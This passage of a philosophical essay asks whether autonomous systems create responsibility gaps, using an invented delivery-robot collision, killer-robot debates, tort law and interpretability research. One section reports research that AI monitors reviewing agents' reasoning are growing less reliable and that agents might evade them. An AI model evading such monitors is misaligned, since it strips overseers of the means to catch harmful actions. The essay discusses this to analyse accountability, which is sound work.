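# Responsibility Gaps for Autonomous Systems: Are They Real, or Does Existing Liability Law Close Them?

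## What it means for no one to be responsible

A responsibility gap occurs when it seems fitting to hold someone responsible for a harm, but there is no one it would be fair to hold responsible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) traces the debate about machines to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody can properly control or predict a machine that keeps learning. The worry concerns learning systems, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data or experience rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Philosophers have raised it most forcefully about autonomous weapons, and have extended it to self-driving cars and medical software. Critics reply that someone can already be held responsible, either because of earlier human choices or under the ordinary law of accidents, though the two sides do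 not always mean the same thing by "responsible".

### The delivery robot

Suppose a small wheeled robot is carrying a customer's dinner across a city. The company that built it (the developer) trained its navigation software on recordings of real streets, tested it and sold it with an operating manual. A delivery firm (the deployer) runs it on approved routes and maintains it as the manual prescribes. The customer (the user) ordered the dinner through an app. The robot veers across the pavement and knocks down a pedestrian, whose medical bills and lost earnings come to $1 million. Nobody commanded the robot to veer, all three parties followed their instructions, and none of them had seen a robot of this model do such a thing.

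The case is invented, but it is close to reported incidents. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports a suit against Starship Technologies by a parking attendant who alleges that one of the company's robots knocked her down in a university garage in 2023. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that a bus driver in Tallinn braked sharply in October 2026 for a delivery robot that had entered a crossing against a red light, and that up to nine passengers were injured.

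The robot caused the hypothetical pedestrian's injuries, and so, less directly, did the engineers who trained it and the customer who ordered dinner. They are all responsible in the sense that a late frost is responsible for a bad harvest, but that settles very little. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, distinguishes causing harm from being to blame for it and from having duties that come with a role. Its example is a scientist handling a glass tube of poison in a laboratory. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but hardly anyone would blame her. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also to blame. In both versions, her job gave her duties before anything went wrong, such as checking her tubes for cracks. Similarly, the robot's developer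 has a duty to test it, and its deployer has a duty to maintain it. People who argue for a responsibility gap can accept that these duties exist.

A person can also owe an answer without being to blame. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Antony Duff imagines a driver who has run into a parked car. The car's owner should not blame the driver immediately, because the driver may have a good explanation. But the owner can expect to hear it, and the driver would deserve criticism just for walking off without giving one. Philosophers call this answerability. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. On its account, an overseer first owes her reasons, and she becomes open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The delivery firm owes the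 pedestrian this kind of explanation even if it was not at fault.

Two more senses of responsibility matter mostly in court. One is liability, which means owing money for a harm, and the other is deserving punishment for it. Someone can be liable without being to blame, and blameworthy conduct is not always a crime.

### When someone is to blame

Arguments for a responsibility gap are mostly about blame. To deserve it, on the usual account, a person must be a moral agent, must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known enough about it. Moral agency is a matter of general powers. Normal adults have them and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes, animals and very young children generally do not. Control and knowledge concern the particular occasion. (Lists differ a little: some writers make a causal link to the harm a separate condition,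 and others treat it as part of control.)

Knowledge is the hardest condition for responsibility to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a wall button in a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him, unless he is to blame for it. If he works there and threw away the operating booklet unread, or if he missed a conspicuous warning sign above the button, he may be to blame for not knowing and therefore indirectly for the broken arm.

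Philosophers also disagree about how specific a person's knowledge must be for them to be responsible. Some require a belief that this particular kind of outcome might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. The answer could determine whether anyone is responsible for what the robot did. Perhaps nobody at either firm could have predicted that it would veer at that spot, but anyone who puts a fleet of robots on busy pavements can predict that one will eventually hit somebody.

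Duff's driver might avoid blame with a justification, which would show that steering into the parked car was the right thing to do because a small boy had run into the road. Avoiding a snail would not justify it. Or he might have an excuse, such as that the steering failed without warning although he had maintained the car conscientiously. He would then have had no good reason to hit the parked car, but it would not be his fault. If he had skipped the maintenance, the excuse would fail. An exemption depends on what someone is, not on what happened. A toddler who breaks a vase needs no excuse, because people do not demand of her what they would demand of an adult.

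Today's robots, like toddlers, are exempt from responsibility. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, one reason is that blame and punishment have no point when their target cannot feel them. If the developer, the deployer and the user each have a good excuse, the pedestrian has no one to hold responsible.

Some harms are no one's fault and leave no gap. When a storm destroys a house despite all reasonable precautions, nobody seriously thinks that someone ought to be to blame. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility there should be, according to robust intuitions, and the amount that can be assigned under leading theories. On this definition a gap can be partial, with several people bearing a little of the blame and nobody bearing the rest. Da Silva also discusses a stricter test from the philosopher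 Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists when something with at least minimal agency did the harm, no one is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been. The robot seems to meet this test, at least if the excuses hold. It was doing a courier's job, and a courier who veered across the pavement on a bicycle and knocked someone down would ordinarily be to blame.

There is also no responsibility gap when someone is to blame but nobody can identify them. In the handbook chapter's example, someone gets chewing gum on their shoe, and whoever dropped it is to blame even if nobody finds out who that was. In a large organisation, it can be hard to tell whether nobody is to blame or the culprit can't be identified, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

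### Four gaps and their causes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that talk of "the" responsibility gap conflates four problems. The robot case has so far illustrated one of them, the culpability gap. Culpability means blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control. Their example is an avoidable crash involving an automated driving system. The driver, the manufacturer, the software suppliers and even the other motorists whose data shaped the system all contributed to the crash, but none could individually have predicted or prevented it.

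Moral accountability is the duty, at least in some circumstances, to explain one's reasons and actions to other people. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system she does not understand may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis. She may have done nothing wrong, and the diagnosis may be correct, but the patient still goes without an explanation. The pedestrian would also go without one if the robot's engineers could not say why it veered.

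Public accountability is the duty of public officials to explain and justify what they do to a forum that can question and judge them. When a government agency adopts decision software, discretion moves from the case officers whom citizens used to meet to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who supplied some US states with systems for allocating welfare benefits and could not or would not say why those systems had failed.

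Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote certain shared goals and values, including preventing harm. A gap opens when the people who build or use a system do not recognise this duty, or lack the ability or motive to fulfil it. One example is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products' effects on privacy are not her concern. Another is a group of soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully but have had too little training to do so.

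Learning is only one of several causes on this account. Bureaucracies and companies were producing harms with no blameworthy individual long before machine learning. Opacity is another cause, and it is only partly technical, because firms also keep secret the workings of systems that their own engineers understand. Even simple software can undermine an operator's knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s that massively overdosed six patients. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, that she failed to notice when the machine was about to give an overdose. If the causes are this mixed, a ban on learning systems would not remove every gap. Nor would new liability rules, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think could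 leave people's moral practices unchanged.

Da Silva objects to putting all four problems under one name, because they have different causes and call for different remedies. Requiring AI systems to be explainable, for example, might help citizens get reasons from an agency but still leave nobody to blame for a death. The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to specify each time which gap one means. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing harms caused by groups of AI agents, specifies that its records are meant for the gaps in culpability and public accountability. Such records can expose a culprit who was hiding, but if everyone had an excuse, even a perfect log would only confirm those excuses.

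### Blame, payment and punishment

The pedestrian might get her $1,000,000 even if no one is to blame, because courts can order payment on several grounds, not all of which involve blame.

Negligence comes closest to it. In *Quiroz v. ALCOA*, the Arizona Supreme Court said a claimant must prove that the defendant had a duty to meet a certain standard of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury with actual damages. The standard is reasonable care under all the circumstances. The main factors, according to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. If a cheap extra sensor would have prevented a foreseeable kind of collision, one of the firms may have been negligent even though everybody followed the manual.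 If no reasonable precaution was missing, the claim fails and the pedestrian bears the loss.

Under strict liability, a defendant who took every precaution still has to pay if the claimant shows that the rule covers the defendant's product or activity and that the harm came from it. If a strict rule applied to delivery robots, the deployer could owe the whole 1,000,000 dollars even though no one at the firm had done anything wrong, which would leave a gap in blame but not in payment.

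To establish criminal guilt, a prosecutor ordinarily has to prove beyond reasonable doubt both a guilty act and a guilty mind, which usually means intention, knowledge or recklessness. Duff points out that this makes criminal responsibility narrower than moral responsibility for many offences. For example, a guest who carelessly knocks over a Ming vase is to blame for breaking it, but is not guilty of criminal damage under English law. Some offences are exceptions. It has been an offence in England to cause polluting matter to enter controlled waters, even for someone who could not reasonably have known about it. Duff considers such convictions unjust because they condemn a person as a wrongdoer as well as exposing her to a penalty. Under English food law, by contrast, a shopkeeper who has sold unsafe food must answer for it in court, but she escapes conviction if she proves that she took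 all reasonable precautions.

In the robot case, nobody intended the collision and, as far as the story goes, nobody knowingly ran an unreasonable risk of it. A prosecutor would have trouble finding anyone to charge with a serious offence, however much the public wanted a culprit. Researchers call this a retribution gap.

### What would close a gap

A doctrine has to pass three tests before it closes a gap. The most basic is that a court applying it can name a responsible party. A rule that made "the operator" pay would fail this test if the developer, deployer and user could each plausibly deny being the operator. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds similar uncertainty with AI agents. People tend to treat an agent's owner as responsible, but the paper leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the act or the organisation that deployed the agent. It calls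 responsibility "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs".

The choice of that person or firm must also be fair. A doctrine can be fair in deciding who pays but unfair in deciding who is to blame, because the requirements differ. Fair blame requires agency, control and knowledge. Fair punishment requires at least that the person had a real opportunity to avoid it. Payment is easier to justify. A firm that earns money by sending robots into the street, and can insure against the accidents, has little reason to object to paying for them. It would have a serious objection if the same judgment also declared its staff wrongdoers.

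Finally, for the doctrine to work in practice, an injured person must be able to afford to prove her case and then collect from a defendant who can pay. Proof can be hard to get. After the Tallinn collision, the city's transport company said that the robot had left the scene. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that Starship, the robot's operator, disputed this, citing telemetry that had the robot waiting safely at the roadside for several minutes. The company blamed the mistake about the red light on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the signals were aligned. All of this may well be true, but the telemetry belongs to Starship, and a passenger who wanted to dispute the explanation would first have to obtain it.

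## The argument that learning systems escape everyone's control

The excuses in the delivery robot case all depend on one fact. The robot learned to steer from data, and nobody could say in advance what it would do on every street. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), expected such cases to become common. His argument rests on five premises:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
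2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator by specifying what the machine will do.
3. Nobody can write such a specification for a machine that learns.
4. People often cannot supervise the machine either, because it is faster than they are or has better information.
5. Society will not give such machines up.

The first four claims are supposed to show that for some harms, nobody can fairly be held responsible. The last rules out the obvious solution of no longer using the machines.

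Matthias's main example is a vehicle on Mars. In the first version, a technician drives it from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible. In the second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses the estimate when it next meets ground that looks similar. It also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on information it had gathered on Mars.

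He also describes a lift in an office tower whose control system adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually settle on the shortest overall waiting time, but it cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for that wait.

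### Control and the manual

Control is a plausible condition for blame, but much less so for liability. Under strict liability, the lift's manufacturer could owe the executive money even if blame requires control. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although in a note on the lift he says that product liability varies between countries and that the moral question remains even where nobody is legally liable. Answerability, which he accepts as one meaning of responsibility, does not depend on control either. The manufacturer can explain why it sold a lift that learns by making mistakes.

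It is also unclear what learning adds to the Mars case. When the remote-controlled vehicle is lost, Matthias accepts that nobody is at fault and that society shares the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. Nobody is wronged in either case, so why is the loss of the self-steering vehicle a gap and not just another accident? His example of a robot dog is more troubling. An advanced version of Sony's AIBO toy learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. This is much closer to the delivery robot, since people would ordinarily look for someone to blame if a person had run into the child.

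The premise about manuals explains why someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles don't explode in normal use. But a manual can guarantee results without listing every movement of the machine. If the lift's manual guarantees that nobody will wait longer than ten minutes, the half-hour wait is a malfunction, and by Matthias's own rule the executive should complain to the manufacturer. If the manual instead warns that very long waits will occasionally happen, the building's owner accepted them by installing the lift, and is responsible under the same rule.

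Matthias could answer that it would be unfair to blame the manufacturer for breaking the promise, because it had no way to guarantee ten minutes. That may be true, but it is a poor reason not to make the manufacturer pay. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual does not properly warn of their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it may matter most to someone the machine has injured.

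### Prediction and inspection

Matthias argues that learning systems are unpredictable partly by tracing the history of programming. In conventional programming, the programmer writes every line and can find and correct every mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers called weights, and Matthias thought that people could study what it had learned only by giving it test inputs and observing the outputs. A system that uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in his lift example, also keeps changing while it works, so earlier test results may no longer hold, and making mistakes is part of how it learns.

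That last concern applies to fewer systems than a reader of his paper might expect. Many models now in use stop learning after training, and their weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version. The developer can therefore test the same model it will release. A product may still store notes from earlier sessions, which changes what the model reads but not its weights. The developer also chose the training data, or at least the methods for collecting it. The Mars programmer could say that the vehicle learned its faulty behavior after deployment, but the developer of a fixed model usually cannot.

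Fixing a system's weights does not make its behaviour predictable, because it will still meet inputs that nobody tested. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that models can behave in new ways in unexpected situations, including ones outside their training data. For example, a delivery robot whose software has not changed since spring can encounter a carnival float for the first time in summer.

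Matthias's description of neural networks as black boxes also needs revision. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B. The audits count the positive and negative activations of each neuron, one of the network's small computing units, separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new result a working hypothesis and says the exact figures depend on what counts as a single job.

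Other work supports the same conclusion. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons were predictable and could be described concisely. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But some researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

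Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron does is far from knowing what the neurons will do together in a situation nobody has tried. Similarly, someone could have an accurate job description for everyone in a company and still be surprised by how the company handled a crisis.

Matthias thinks that people who cannot predict a machine often cannot watch it and step in either. A remote clinic uses a program to diagnose lung cancer because it has no pathologist, so nobody there can check the program's diagnoses. Nobody can direct sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building in real time. He also includes cases where supervision is impossible "for economic reasons". These cases are different, because somebody has usually decided that supervision was too expensive, and that person can be asked to defend the decision.

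The supervisor also need not be human. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that it is now common for one language model to review another's actions and written reasoning so that it can block harmful actions in time. Such a monitor can keep up with a fast machine. But the report also found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), likewise expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. One reason is that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, which Lindsey (2026) gives as a reason for a change in Anthropic's research in *Interpretability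 team priorities update*.

These findings are compatible with the ones about neurons, because researchers can take their time studying a model's parts, whereas a monitor has to catch an agent misbehaving while it works. Better inspection would mostly help people explain a harm afterwards, and worse monitoring makes it harder to prevent one. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, warn that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, which is true if nobody can work out what an agent did or why. But a developer who knows from the same evidence that its monitors are getting less reliable, and deploys its agents anyway, cannot later plead that it had no idea one might evade them.

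The claim that society will not give up learning machines is the weakest of the five. Matthias defends it with examples from planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis, where it is plausible, but it is much less plausible for a toy robot dog. Societies can also reject one use of a technology and keep the others, as most countries have agreed to do with anti-personnel landmines. If a city could have kept delivery robots off its busiest pavements, then somebody chose to allow them there.

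### Knowing the error rate

Matthias admits in a note that makers can predict their machines' behavior statistically. They might know, for example, that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. He argues that such predictions don't help settle who is responsible, because they don't guarantee that a machine will not make errors.

But people hold haulage firms responsible for running lorries even though nobody can guarantee that the brakes will work, so a guarantee is too much to require. Suppose that delivery robots knock someone down once in every million trips, and that a firm plans five million trips next year. It should expect to injure five pedestrians. If collisions are independent of one another, the chance of a year with none is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. The firm cannot predict who will be hit or where, but it can be almost certain that someone will be. That is enough to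 give it a duty to look for precautions and a good reason to buy insurance.

Knowingly taking a risk with others' safety is blameworthy only if the risk is unacceptable, since plenty of people knowingly take small risks of this kind without doing anything wrong. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, explain this with a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability a system ought to have. Setting this level requires weighing the system's value against the cost of making it safer, the harm its failures would do, and who would suffer it.

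Their first illustration is a bridge that collapses. If somebody drove a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If everyone followed a legal standard that was too lax, and the engineer had no reason to know it, the public is responsible. But if the bridge met a proper standard and fell in a flood expected only once in 300 years, perhaps no one is responsible.

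A drug is a better comparison for learning systems, because a single bad outcome does not show whether a drug works as well as it should. Simpson and Müller suppose that no more than one patient in 1,000 ought to hallucinate after taking the malaria drug Mefloquine. When a patient called Andy hallucinates, judging whether the drug has met that standard requires figures for everyone who took it. The company is responsible for his hallucinations either way, because it sold a product that it knew could cause serious harm, and it may owe him compensation. But it is not to blame if the drug was as reliable as morality required.

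This seems the right reply to Matthias. Knowing a system's error rate can be enough to make a firm answer for a harm and pay for it. That knowledge is enough to blame the firm only if the firm should not have accepted the rate or should have reduced it.

### Sparrow's argument against killer robots

A tolerable error rate is harder to accept when the errors kill people. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. There is no targeting error or confusion about orders. The machine has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be a burden or that the bombing would frighten others, but they do not justify the attack. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when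 a machine does it.

Robert Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. When an autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and he argues that none of them can justly be held responsible. He concludes that it is wrong to deploy such a weapon.

The requirement rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow says that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. The requirement also has a practical basis, because courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that sometimes no one is responsible for an accident in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave no one responsible.

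Programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, its choices may also reflect that experience more than the programmers' code. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

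He thinks holding the machine responsible would make sense only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering that could move them to sympathy or remorse. Nobody would be satisfied to hear that the robot was "suffering" because its gears needed oil. A machine that could suffer in the required way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would only put one person at risk instead of another.

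That leaves the commanding officer, and the argument depends mostly on excluding her. Sparrow admits that a merely unpredictable autonomous weapon would be like long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who ordered them fired is responsible when they do. He therefore needs the stronger claim that the weapon really chooses its own targets and that nobody else is responsible for what an agent does autonomously.

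This claim is doubtful even for human beings. Someone who hires an assassin is responsible for the murder, although the assassin is as autonomous as anyone. The person who hired him wanted the victim dead, while the officer did not want anyone to bomb surrendering soldiers, but that difference concerns her intentions, not her weapon's autonomy. Sparrow is surely right that it would be unjust to punish her as though she had ordered the bombing herself. But she may still have something to answer for, and he says the relatives are owed an answer.

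He also considers having a human approve every attack. He thinks this would avoid the problem for a while, but armies will be under pressure to drop the requirement because combat is getting too fast for human decisions and the enemy can attack the communication links. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. His conclusion is mainly about future weapons. He agrees that those that existed in 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray.

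### Simpson and Müller on tolerable risk

Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that an agent can be too autonomous for its commander to be responsible, yet not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. Simpson and Müller think the example proves the opposite. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. Even when the task is legitimate, giving dangerous equipment to someone who is not yet competent to use it is negligent, like giving a learner driver the keys and staying at home.

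They agree that such a gap can exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, no one was fully responsible for his death. But no one had armed those boys and sent them out to kill, as armies do with robots, so the officers and politicians who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon remain responsible for its unjust killings.

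Simpson and Müller hold that engineers must build an autonomous weapon to the required tolerance level, commanders must use it within its limits, and governments must regulate both. Even if they all do so, the weapon may kill some civilians, and nobody will be to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller accept this, provided that the weapon distributes risk fairly.

The obvious worry is that an army that replaces its soldiers with robots protects its own people but exposes civilians on the other side to a new danger they never agreed to. To decide when this is fair, Simpson and Müller start from an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. They take policies E and F from Lenman and add G and H.

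| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E by making a million people five times more likely to die than before, so those people have a strong complaint. Under G nobody is worse off than before, though some gain more than others. H would be fairer still, but using robots cannot achieve it, because robots remove the danger to one side's soldiers and leave some danger to the other side's civilians.

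Simpson and Müller argue that killer robots can be like policy G. They compare the risk to civilians with that of a war fought by human soldiers, who also kill civilians, rather than with peace. They therefore set two conditions. The robots must pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Whether real robots would meet these conditions is an open question, and the roboticists they cite disagree. It is easiest to imagine robots meeting them where there are few civilians, such as under water or in air-to-air combat. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban". They allow that the law might reasonably demand perfect reliability, even though morality does not, because such a demand could give people a reason to prevent more deaths.

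This is a good reply to the claim that deployment is always wrong, but the conditions need to be stricter than they look, because an average can hide a policy like F. One of their examples is a robot in Syria that attacks pickup trucks with heavy machine guns on the back. If the robot killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would, but more of the farmers who carry irrigation pipes on their pickups, those farmers would be in the position of the unlucky million, and it would be no comfort to them that other civilians were safer. A regulator would have to ask for error rates for each group of civilians as well as for the total.

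## Whether blame is missing or only indirect

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that responsibility gaps do not exist. On this kind of argument, either everyone who built, tested and ran the delivery robot took proper care or somebody did not. If everyone did, the collision was an accident and blaming anyone would be a mistake. If somebody was careless, that person is to blame, but only indirectly, because the carelessness came earlier and could no longer be corrected when the robot veered.

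On their definition, a gap exists exactly if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, yet it is impossible to blame any human for it. Due care all round defeats the claim that blame is fitting, while earlier carelessness supplies a human to blame. (Their "artificial agents" include companies and other organisations, which raise problems of their own.)

The usual example of indirect blame is the drunk driver. He may be too drunk to avoid hitting someone, but he could have left the car at home while he was sober. Indirect blame can also fall on someone who was nowhere near the accident, such as a saboteur who damaged another person's car before it crashed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply this to machines by distinguishing operators, who contribute directly to what a system does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. In one of their examples, a mechanical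 failure injures a factory worker after the safety officers and managers left out a crucial safety measure. The staff running that part of the factory have an excuse, because the safety measures were not their job, but the officers and managers do not. A fully self-driving car has no operators, so any human blame has to fall on its enablers.

This also answers a worry that companies will use their machines to escape blame. Someone who sets up a machine to do harm for that purpose is to blame for setting it up.

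Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the very idea of a gap is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. A gap would require blame to be both fitting and impossible, so there are no gaps.

The conclusion follows, but it rules out less than it appears to. People who worry about gaps often mean that blame *seems* fitting, and it can seem fitting when it isn't. Da Silva's definition, which compares robust intuitions with leading theories, also involves no contradiction, since people may intuitively find more blame fitting than the theories allow. The dilemma about care and carelessness is the better argument because it could explain why the intuitions mislead.

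They also object to Himmelreich's test, which asks whether a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. They call the comparison an anthropomorphic mistake because a robot is not a moral agent. In their view, it is more like a young child than an adult courier, and nobody minds if a young child's mishap leaves no one to blame. This is a fair point about the robot itself, but if a delivery firm sent five-year-olds across a city with hot meals, people would blame the firm.

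### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is what they call a control gap. An agent has one when its actual control over events "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A delivery robot lacks this ability, but its developer can build it to act as if it had some moral control, for instance by making it slow down near people.

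How much control is enough depends on risk. An agent has a control gap if it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk, as the drunk driver does. A sober and careful driver who hits someone because the sun was in her eyes has no control gap, however terrible the accident. A robot that has never hurt anyone may still have a control gap that nobody has noticed. The notion is useful to regulators because they can look for control gaps before there is any harm to blame anyone for.

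The acceptable risk may also be lower for machines than for people, because people forgive some flaws that are part of being human. A robot slightly safer than the average courier might therefore still have a control gap.

Designers, manufacturers, regulators and other enablers have a duty to prevent or close these gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call it a second-order duty, because it is meant to ensure that an agent can fulfil its ordinary obligations. They describe four ways to fulfil it. The most ambitious is to turn the machine into a moral agent, which doesn't help with today's delivery robots. The developer could instead give a human operator meaningful control, for which she needs a stop button and also an understanding of how the robot works and how to influence it. The developer could also add safety barriers, such as a speed limiter or a soft bumper. Or the city could restrict where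 the robots may go.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far when they say that a machine's control gap must be due to its enablers' failure to fulfil this duty. Suppose a sensor has a hidden flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed, and the flaw makes the robot far more dangerous than it should be. The robot then poses an unacceptable risk, but nobody has done anything wrong. So there can be a control gap with no one to blame, at least until somebody discovers the flaw and keeps the robots running.

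In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a "control misalignment" is a problem with how control is distributed.

### Expecting harm without knowing what kind

The dilemma is harder to apply when a developer expects something to go wrong but has no idea what. A firm that knows its robots sometimes knock people down can at least work on preventing that. Suppose instead that the developer's last three models each did a different dangerous thing in their first year, and that no test had revealed any of them. The developer is fairly sure that the new model will also do something dangerous that testing has missed. It releases the model anyway, and the robot veers into the pedestrian.

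Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible for such harms. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, report two answers from the debate about weapons. Heather Roff accepts that programmers must take due care and may be partly responsible if they don't, but thinks responsibility for a wrongful act requires some degree of knowledge that it would occur. Himmelreich argues that a commander who cannot control a particular harm may still control the risk of it, and that this is enough to hold the commander responsible.

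Himmelreich's answer fits the developer better. Many precautions work even when the developer can't predict what will go wrong. It could start with ten robots instead of a thousand, run a longer trial, or pay someone to watch the robots and stop them. If it took every reasonable precaution of this kind and the remaining risk was acceptable, the collision was an accident. If it skipped one, it is to blame for taking an unjustified risk, even though it never imagined a robot veering across a pavement.

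The developer's share of the blame for the collision itself is less clear. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the new model had a dangerous fault, and that a longer trial would have found half of such faults in time to fix them. By skipping the trial, the developer raised the chance of releasing a faulty robot from 5% to 10%. If such a fault then injures someone, there is only a 50% chance that the trial would have prevented the injury. The developer is to blame for skipping the trial, but the pedestrian might have been injured even if the trial had been run.

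Even blame for skipping the trial depends on what the developer's staff believed. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a disagreement about when ignorance is culpable. Michael Zimmerman argues that ignorance is culpable only if it results from earlier wrongdoing that the person knew was wrong. George Sher argues that someone can be responsible without ever being aware of acting wrongly, if her ignorance came from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make her the person she is. Zimmerman would probably excuse a manager who sincerely thought a longer trial was pointless. Sher could blame her if she thought so because she had never taken strangers' safety seriously. Sher's view seems closer to how people judge careless drivers, many of whom are confident that they drive well.

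### Answering for a harm without blame

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI does harm, the problem is that too many people are responsible for it. He uses "responsible" to mean answerable, and he claims that answerability can be strict, meaning it requires no fault. He holds that a person is answerable if they caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind.

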